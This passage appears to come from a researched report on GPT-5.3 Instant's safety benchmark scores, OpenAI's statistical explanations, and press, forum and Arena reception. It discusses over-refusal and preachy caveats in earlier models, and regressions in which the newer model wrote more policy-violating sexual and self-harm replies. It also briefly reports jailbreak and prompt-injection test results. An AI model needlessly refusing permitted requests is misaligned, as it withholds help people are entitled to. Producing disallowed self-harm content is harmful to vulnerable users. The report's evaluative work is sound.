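| Emotional reliance | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.992 | +4.0 |
| Self-harm | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.911 | −0.9 |

These scores are for individual replies, so they can make a model look safer than it would seem in a long conversation. If each reply had an independent 91.1% chance of passing, about 61% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one failure. With GPT-5.2 Instant's score, it would be about 57%. Real failures probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower both figures.

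The tests also set a low bar. Mowshowitz objects in *GPT 5.5*, a review of a later system card, that they measure only whether the model violated policy. A reply to someone in distress could pass and still be cold or useless.

### Checking OpenAI's average

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant scored above GPT-5.1 Instant and below GPT-5.2 Instant on average. The comparison with GPT-5.2 Instant holds up, but the one with GPT-5.1 Instant depends on which tests go into the average:

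| Tests averaged, with equal weight | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Production Benchmarks | 0.909 | 0.916 | 0.905 |
| The same eight and the three simulated conversations | 0.899 | 0.927 | 0.921 |
| Production Benchmarks without nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.945 | 0.928 | 0.902 |

On the eight benchmarks alone, GPT-5.3 Instant scores slightly below GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI doesn't explain its calculation in the card, but it may have included the simulated conversations or given more weight to categories with more prompts.

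One very low score, 0.656 for nonviolent illicit behavior, also pulls down GPT-5.1 Instant's average. Without that category, its average is more than four points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant's.

None of these averages summarizes safety well, because they give a gory story the same weight as instructions for self-harm. Most people would not accept worse replies about self-harm in exchange for better ones about fraud.

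### OpenAI's explanations

OpenAI said the declines in test scores for graphic violence and violent illicit behavior had "low statistical significance", meaning they could easily be due to chance. It didn't publish the calculation or the number of prompts.

In its May system card, OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which looks only at prompts where one model passed and the other failed. Readers therefore can't work out the statistical significance from the scores alone. Suppose an older model passes 90 out of 100 prompts and a newer one passes 84. If the newer model fails six prompts that the older one passed and passes none that the older one failed, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it fails eight and gains two, the score still drops by six points, but the probability is about 11%.

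OpenAI said it found no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the model on live traffic. This is somewhat reassuring, because live traffic reflects ordinary use. But OpenAI had said in November that such measurements have wide error bars, because undesirable responses are extremely rare and the trials are fairly small.

A live trial could easily miss an increase like the one on the self-harm benchmark, where the failure rate rose about 36%, from 7.7% to 10.5%. Suppose the old model gave one bad reply per 100,000 in live use, and OpenAI collected a million replies from each model. The same relative increase would mean about 14 bad replies instead of 10, and chance alone could easily create or hide a difference of four.

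OpenAI promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the live results differed from the benchmarks. In May, it repeated the promise in the same words for GPT-5.5 Instant, without reporting what it had learned about GPT-5.3 Instant.

For sexual content, OpenAI relied on system-level safeguards, the filters and controls around the model. This is reasonable, since a filter can block a disallowed reply after the model writes it. The benchmarks don't measure how well these safeguards worked, because OpenAI runs the tests on the model alone. If a filter caught 80% of the disallowed replies from both models, for example, the failure rates would fall to about 1.5% for GPT-5.2 Instant and 2.7% for GPT-5.3 Instant, but the newer model would still be worse by the same proportion.

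OpenAI published no test of how well GPT-5.3 Instant and its filters together handled sexual content. It did test GPT-5.5 Instant together with its filters after that model did worse on some biological safety tests, and OpenAI reports that adding automated monitors significantly improved the results. OpenAI described the sexual content safeguards for GPT-5.3 Instant as being in ChatGPT, so developers using the model through the API may not have had the same protection.

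### The scores two months later

OpenAI tested the older models again for the system card of GPT-5.5 Instant. These were the results in May, with the change from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant in percentage points:

| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Change from 5.2 to 5.3 | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.921 | 0.959 | 0.925 | −3.4 | 0.934 |
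| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.907 | 0.947 | 0.927 | −2.0 | 0.957 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | +1.9 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.923 | 0.852 | 0.904 | +5.2 | 0.827 |
| Self-harm | 0.836 | 0.936 | 0.884 | −5.2 | 0.878 |
| Gore | 0.844 | 0.766 | 0.867 | +10.1 | 0.703 |
| Sexual content | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.857 | −8.3 | 0.806 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.845 | −6.3 | 0.810 |
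| Mental health, simulated conversations | 0.818 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.995 | +0.3 | 0.963 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.842 | 0.976 | 0.924 | −5.2 | 0.913 |

Two of the biggest changes from March reversed direction. GPT-5.3 Instant went from seven points worse than GPT-5.2 Instant to ten points better on graphic violence, which OpenAI now called gore, and from nine points better to two points worse on nonviolent illicit behavior.

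The drop for sexual content grew from 6.0 points to 8.3, and the drop for self-harm grew from 2.8 to 5.2. In simulated conversations, the self-harm drop grew from 0.9 points to 5.2. The drop for violent illicit behavior was 3.4 points, almost as large as in March, so OpenAI may have been too quick to play it down.

The May table also includes one of the most serious categories, sexual content involving minors, on which GPT-5.3 Instant scored 6.3 points lower than its predecessor. OpenAI had reported this category for GPT-5.2 Instant in December but left it out of the March card without explanation. If the drop was already there in March, the omission made the results look less worrying.

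### Why the scores moved so much

Some of the change in scores must come from the tests themselves. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.853 on nonviolent illicit behavior in November, 0.656 in March and 0.907 in May. OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT on 11 March, so the company had little reason to keep improving it.

GPT-5.2 Instant's score on graphic violence fell from 0.946 in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) to 0.852 in March 2026 and 0.766 in May. A stricter grader or different prompts could explain the drop even if the model didn't change. When OpenAI introduced some of these tests in October 2025, it wrote that they "may evolve over time".

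The model may also have changed, because the May scores came after the 16 March update. But that update focused on follow-up tone, so it is unlikely to explain a large improvement on gore.

Some categories also seem to have very few prompts. The two imperfect extremism scores in May, 0.981 and 0.943, match passing 52 and 50 of 53 prompts. All four graphic violence scores are consistent with a set of 128 prompts. If those guesses are right, one bad reply about extremism lowers the score by almost 0.02, and the March drop in the graphic violence score came from about nine prompts.

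Graders also make mistakes. When the larger GPT-5.5 scored badly on hate, OpenAI traced this to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policy allows such translations. OpenAI described no similar review of GPT-5.3 Instant's failures.

So the safest comparison is between models in the same card. OpenAI warns in its August card that scores from earlier cards generally aren't directly comparable with the new ones. By that standard, the drops in sexual content and self-harm deserve the most confidence, because they appear in both comparisons. But the two cards probably share many prompts, so they aren't independent confirmation.

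### GPT-5.5 Instant and the remaining tests

GPT-5.5 Instant, the next default model, didn't reverse the decline. It scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant on both kinds of sexual content and more than 16 points lower on gore. OpenAI found that only the drops on gore and general sexual content were statistically significant. The unweighted average of the eight benchmarks in the May table fell from 0.901 to 0.857.

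The drop in the gore score matters less than its size suggests, because OpenAI's gore policy covers graphic or gratuitously bloody content, not help with violence. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz doesn't mind a model writing gore for someone who wants it, but calls the score a "canary" because a company that can't control gore may have trouble controlling other things.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant's scores on illicit behavior improved with later updates in May and June. Its score for violent requests rose from 0.913 to 0.959 and then 0.967, and its score for nonviolent requests rose from 0.957 to 0.984 and then 0.987. In the same comparison, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.901 for violent requests and 0.934 for nonviolent ones.

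The May card also included some results missing from the March card. On prompts containing images, GPT-5.3 Instant scored at least 0.987 on hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, so its problems with sexual content didn't appear in those tests. It scored 0.990 against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in material it reads, such as an email. GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant both scored 0.992, while GPT-5.1 Instant scored only 0.561.

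OpenAI found no meaningful difference between GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant in a test for gender stereotypes. GPT-5.5 Instant was worse than GPT-5.3 Instant at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but OpenAI called that result "directional rather than definitive". The March card has no jailbreak test, although GPT-5.2 Instant had scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on one in December (0.878 against 0.976).

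### Did removing caveats cause the drops?

OpenAI set out to make GPT-5.3 Instant less cautious, and the model then wrote more replies that OpenAI's policy disallows, so it is natural to suspect a link. Caveats and refusals may also share a cause, and in the archery example the model dropped both.

But the missing caveats probably don't explain much. A sexual scene that the policy forbids should fail with or without a disclaimer. Self-harm may be an exception, because a reply might pass only if it points the person to a crisis line. This is hard to know because OpenAI hasn't published the grader's instructions.

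A more plausible explanation is that as the model learned to add fewer caveats, it also became more willing to go ahead with borderline requests in general, including some it should have refused. That would probably have made most categories worse, but the results were mixed. Results for hate and extremism improved in both cards, and those for nonviolent illicit behavior improved in March. OpenAI might have given the model extra safety training in those categories, which would have hidden the effect.

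A gradual change in how OpenAI trained its models on sexual content would explain their falling scores in this area at least as well as the March effort to reduce caveats. In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant, the same model users found preachy, generally refused fewer requests for sexualized text, so its models were becoming more permissive about sex before that effort. The scores then fell with GPT-5.3 Instant and again with GPT-5.5 Instant.

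The mental health results are also evidence against the idea that a less comforting tone is less safe. GPT-5 Instant's score on an earlier mental health test rose from 0.251 in August 2025 to 0.944 in October, after the training that may have encouraged phrases like "take a breath". If those phrases had caused the improvement, a model that used fewer of them should have lost much of it. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.985 in March and 1.000 in May, though on simulated conversations rather than the earlier test.

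A model also doesn't have to become less safe as it becomes more helpful. Yuan and colleagues improved both safety and helpfulness in their experiments. OpenAI's updates to GPT-5.5 Instant provide further support. The company promised less padding in May and better restraint in June, while the model's safety scores on illicit behavior rose. Those updates may have included separate safety training, so they show only that a company can improve both together.

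Removing caveat text probably did little harm. A general loosening of caution may well have contributed to the drop in self-harm scores, and perhaps to the drop in sexual content scores, but the evidence is mostly that the changes happened at the same time.

### What test would tell

As an easy first test, OpenAI could take GPT-5.2 Instant's existing passing replies to the self-harm and sexual-content prompts, delete only the caveats, and grade them again. If nearly all still passed, the caveats weren't what made those replies safe. If many failed, OpenAI would know which caveats to keep.

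This wouldn't show whether the model's judgment had loosened, because the edited replies would still contain the older model's refusals. To test that, OpenAI would have to train two versions of the model that differ only in whether they got the training meant to reduce caveats. It would then give both versions the same hard prompts several times and count caveats, refusals and disallowed replies separately. If safety dropped only in the version that got the training, that would be strong evidence that the training caused the drop.

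The test would need more prompts than some of the current categories seem to have. If each version got different prompts, an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the one in sexual content would require about 400 prompts per version. The same chance of detecting the smaller drop in self-harm would require about 1,650 per version. OpenAI gives both versions the same prompts, which could reduce those numbers.

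Neither experiment would show how many ordinary users were affected. OpenAI can estimate that by taking conversations from recent traffic, removing identifying details, having the new model rewrite the last reply, and automatically labeling the result. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card, it used this method to estimate that 99.9534% of that model's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking two days after GPT-5.3 Instant, but neither edition of GPT-5.3 Instant's launch card includes such an estimate.

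## How the release was received

Most press coverage of GPT-5.3 Instant was positive, while users who posted about it were divided. In blind comparisons, people slightly preferred GPT-5.2 Instant, the model it replaced.

The blind comparisons deserve the most weight because they involved thousands of votes from people who didn't know which model wrote each answer. Launch-day articles are fairly reliable about what OpenAI announced, but their writers had little time to try the model. Forum posts show what pleased or annoyed people, but not how common those feelings were.

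Usage figures would be weak evidence of how people liked the model, because most got it without choosing it. The number of paying users who went back to GPT-5.2 Instant would be more useful, since they had to do that deliberately.

### How the press described it

Some writers were mainly relieved. TechRadar's *‘We heard your feedback loud and clear’* (2026) looked forward to a chatbot that behaved less like "an annoying pedant", but teased OpenAI for the "slightly desperate wording" of its promise to reduce the cringe. 9to5Mac also expected fewer formulaic replies, "assuming everything goes as intended".

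Sherwood News saw the release as a loosening of ChatGPT's guardrails, and wrote that the new model would "let more things slide". But an OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the model didn't support adult content and that OpenAI had no date for adding it. VentureBeat's article, *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8% as OpenAI shifts focus*, also reported the lower safety scores for sexual content and self-harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reported those scores in more general terms, and also reported the small drop on HealthBench.

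The most common interpretation was that OpenAI had changed its priorities. VentureBeat wrote that accuracy was overtaking performance as the company's selling point. TechRadar described a shift in focus from solving difficult problems to being pleasant to use. Gizchina's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) called the drop on HealthBench a trade-off that OpenAI seemed willing to make for a more fluid model, but OpenAI never said it had made one.

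This interpretation didn't last long. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking for difficult professional work, so it clearly hadn't lost interest in performance.

The Next Web wrote that the update looked incremental but was part of an industry-wide shift toward cheaper, faster and more reliable systems. The first claim has proved more accurate than the second, since the model was one of many small revisions to Instant.

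Much of the launch-day coverage simply repeated OpenAI's announcement, sometimes with mistakes. SiliconANGLE, for example, blamed the old refusals on "earlier versions of GPT-5.3", when OpenAI was describing GPT-5.2 Instant. Articles calling the new model less preachy therefore don't all count as independent findings.

### The Pentagon backlash

OpenAI released the model while many people were angry with the company for having just signed an agreement with the Pentagon on using its technology in classified military operations. Its rival Anthropic had refused to sign such a contract days earlier. The Hindu linked the release to the backlash in its headline, *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.3 Instant amidst backlash over Pentagon agreement* (2026). Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant, a model that's supposed to be "less cringe"* joked that a less cringe model was one of OpenAI's first offerings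 to customers after the backlash began.

US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday, 28 February, to nearly four times Friday's number, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* by Lee (2026), an analyst at Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. This figure doesn't measure the share of users who left. If one user in 10,000 normally deleted the app each day, about four in 10,000 did so that Saturday.

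Lee also reports a jump in negative reviews of ChatGPT, while Anthropic's Claude reached the top of the US App Store. App ratings from early March are nearly useless for judging the new model, because a negative review might have been about the Pentagon rather than the model.

GPT-5.3 Instant launched only three days after the surge in uninstalls, so OpenAI almost certainly didn't develop it in response to the backlash. The company had been trying to fix ChatGPT's tone since January, and before the launch it reviewed the model's safety in online experiments as well as benchmark tests. The Hindu and Neowin pointed out the timing, but neither showed that the backlash caused the release, and there is no good evidence that it did.

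OpenAI could still have chosen the launch date, or the announcement's friendly wording, with the backlash in mind. But it had other reasons to launch in early March. Gizchina noted that the launch came straight after a release by Google. OpenAI was also about to release GPT-5.4. VentureBeat reports that on launch day, OpenAI posted on X that GPT-5.4 was coming "sooner than you think".

### What users wrote

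SiliconANGLE described reactions on social media as mixed. Some people liked the more direct answers, some only wanted to criticize the Pentagon contract, and others missed the intimacy of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had retired from ChatGPT on 13 February. The article doesn't quote any of these users or estimate the size of each group.

In the launch discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, several people had been waiting for a change like this. One called the update "well needed if the changes work as advertised". This commenter could ignore rambling, but found it exhausting when GPT-5.2 made assumptions about them and then treated those assumptions as facts. Another quoted the older model's explanation of why it wouldn't fully help with the archery question and hoped newer models would stop writing like that.

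Others thought OpenAI was fixing the wrong thing. These were some of their complaints:

- **Stock phrases:** One user was tired of "Why it matters" and "the big picture" in every answer. Changing the personality settings hadn't helped, because ChatGPT then announced that it was about to be concise.
- **Punctuation:** Another went through the sample answers in OpenAI's announcement and found seven uses of the long dash, of which they considered only one correct. The samples came from both the old model and the new one.
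- **Age checks:** A user who didn't want to show OpenAI any ID said ChatGPT treated them like a teenager and told them to ask their parents about everything. They doubted that the update would solve this, and had stopped using ChatGPT in everyday life.
- **The Instant tier itself:** One commenter called Instant models "absolute slop tier" and said the Thinking models were more useful and had a better tone. Another said that whenever colleagues complained about ChatGPT botching a task, they turned out to have been using Instant.

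An OpenAI employee replied that Instant models were faster and more tuned to ChatGPT, but less accurate. The employee said the company would prefer to offer a single option, but that any one choice would be worse for some users.

One commenter defended ChatGPT, finding its style a bit like an infomercial but not understanding why people hated it so much, since they could skip the silly phrases and read the information. The same person had already switched to Claude because they disliked OpenAI's leadership, so people who left ChatGPT that month were not necessarily reacting to its writing.

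The archery example caused an argument. A few people found it unsettling that OpenAI would advertise help with long-range projectiles just after signing a military contract, and one suspected an attempt to make military uses seem normal. Someone else explained that OpenAI needed an obviously harmless question that the old model would still treat too cautiously. This explanation is better because it requires no hidden motive, though the example was still an awkward one to publish that week.

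Another exchange shows that a single test proves little. A user asked ChatGPT for three jokes about white people and got them, but ChatGPT refused the same user's requests for jokes about Black people and about trans people. A second user tried the same requests in fresh chats while logged out, and ChatGPT refused all three. Neither user said which model had answered.

Many of these comments judged something other than GPT-5.3 Instant, mostly GPT-5.2, OpenAI's samples or OpenAI itself. In a launch-day copy of the Hacker News thread, people were still reporting that they couldn't find the model in their menus. The forum's users also know far more about AI models than most people do, so their contempt for the Instant tier is little evidence of what people who use ChatGPT for everyday tasks, such as planning dinner, think of it.

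### Side-by-side tests

TechRadar published the most useful hands-on test. Eric Hal Schwartz, who had also written the outlet's hopeful launch article, gave both models the same five prompts. Three were questions about burnt toast, forgotten bags and a smelly dishwasher, and the other two tested different skills.

When asked to explain quantum computing to a teenager in a classroom, GPT-5.2 gave a useful comparison with flipping coins, but kept telling the reader not to worry about finding the subject hard. GPT-5.3 Instant dropped most of the reassurance and sounded like a teacher trying to be cool.

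The other prompt asked for the year's most surprising developments in AI and why they mattered to ordinary people. GPT-5.2's answer covered several trends without a clear focus. GPT-5.3 Instant's answer was more focused, but its main finding was that AI assistants were becoming everyday tools, which would surprise few people in 2026. Schwartz saw little sign that it had combined several sources, although OpenAI had advertised better use of the web.

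Schwartz preferred the newer model's answer in all five comparisons, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the two models were equally good. But Schwartz knew which model was which, and the prompts were meant to provoke cringe. The test is decent evidence that GPT-5.3 Instant was less cringe on such prompts, but little evidence about ordinary use. Dogra saw less of a difference between the two models' poems.

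### Blind votes

Arena, a website for comparing AI models, shows visitors two answers to their prompt without naming the models that wrote them. They choose the better answer or call it a tie, and only then learn which model wrote which. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* has a copy of the rankings from March 2026, and MUFG's *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026) lists the order on 8 April:

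| Model | Score in March | Votes | Rank in March | Rank on 8 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 High | 1485 ± 9 | 5,000 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 1482 ± 6 | 10,000 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1464 ± 7 | 8,900 | 15 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1463 ± 8 | 5,000 | 17 | 16 |

The scores predict that a model leading another by *d* points will win 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>) of their comparisons that don't end in a tie. With its 18-point lead, GPT-5.2 Instant should beat GPT-5.3 Instant in about 53% of them. Allowing for the margins of error, the true figure is probably between 51% and 54%.

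The older model's lead is probably real, but most people wouldn't notice it in a single chat. The result is still embarrassing for OpenAI, which had presented the new model as more pleasant to talk to.

GPT-5.3 Instant's drop from 15th to 22nd looks worse than it was. Of the seven models that moved ahead of it, four had joined the rankings only since 26 March, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), and the other three had been at most three points behind it in March.

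Arena was also comparing GPT-5.3 Instant with a strong predecessor, the 10 February version of GPT-5.2 Instant, which OpenAI had already updated to have a more measured tone. AIgazine's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat-latest climbs to Arena top 5 with 1478 score* reports that this version scored 40 points higher than an earlier version of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3 Instant did not beat the February version, but if the earlier version was the Instant model from December, GPT-5.3 Instant still scored roughly 26 points higher than the model that had started the complaints.

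Arena's voters don't mainly reward skill at hard problems. On MUFG's list, GPT-5.2 Instant is 8th and a reasoning version of GPT-5.2 is 40th. The ranking is therefore fairly relevant to a release focused on conversation, but it could still miss much of what OpenAI tried to improve.

For example, suppose a model needlessly refuses 2% of prompts and wins only a tenth of those comparisons. If fixing the refusals raised that share to half, its overall win rate would rise by just 0.8 percentage points, or about six points on Arena. That is less than the margin of error on GPT-5.3 Instant's score, so a small decline in the quality of ordinary answers could easily hide the improvement.

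A single vote also can't measure how irritating a phrase like "you're not broken" becomes with repetition. The votes may cover more than one version of the model, since OpenAI updated it on 16 March to reduce teaser-style endings.

GPT-4o ranked 38th in April, 16 places below GPT-5.3 Instant. People who wanted GPT-4o back might reasonably say that they missed a familiar companion, and that strangers comparing single answers can't measure that.

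### Verdicts up to May

GPT-5.3 Instant didn't hold people's attention for long. Arena's news round-up *March 2026* (2026) called the GPT-5.4 family "the month's biggest arrival" and left GPT-5.3 Instant out of its highlights.

When GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant in May, Arena announced that the new model ranked fifth for conversations with several turns and 11th for prompts with images. These ranks aren't directly comparable with the April rank of 22nd, which was for text prompts of all kinds.

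Arena also changed which votes it counted on 12 May. It began including votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into blind comparisons partway through, and planned to add such votes from as far back as March. These votes should test tone better, because the voter has already been talking to a model for a while. Arena warned that the scores of models active that spring might shift slightly, so GPT-5.3 Instant's March and April scores weren't necessarily final.
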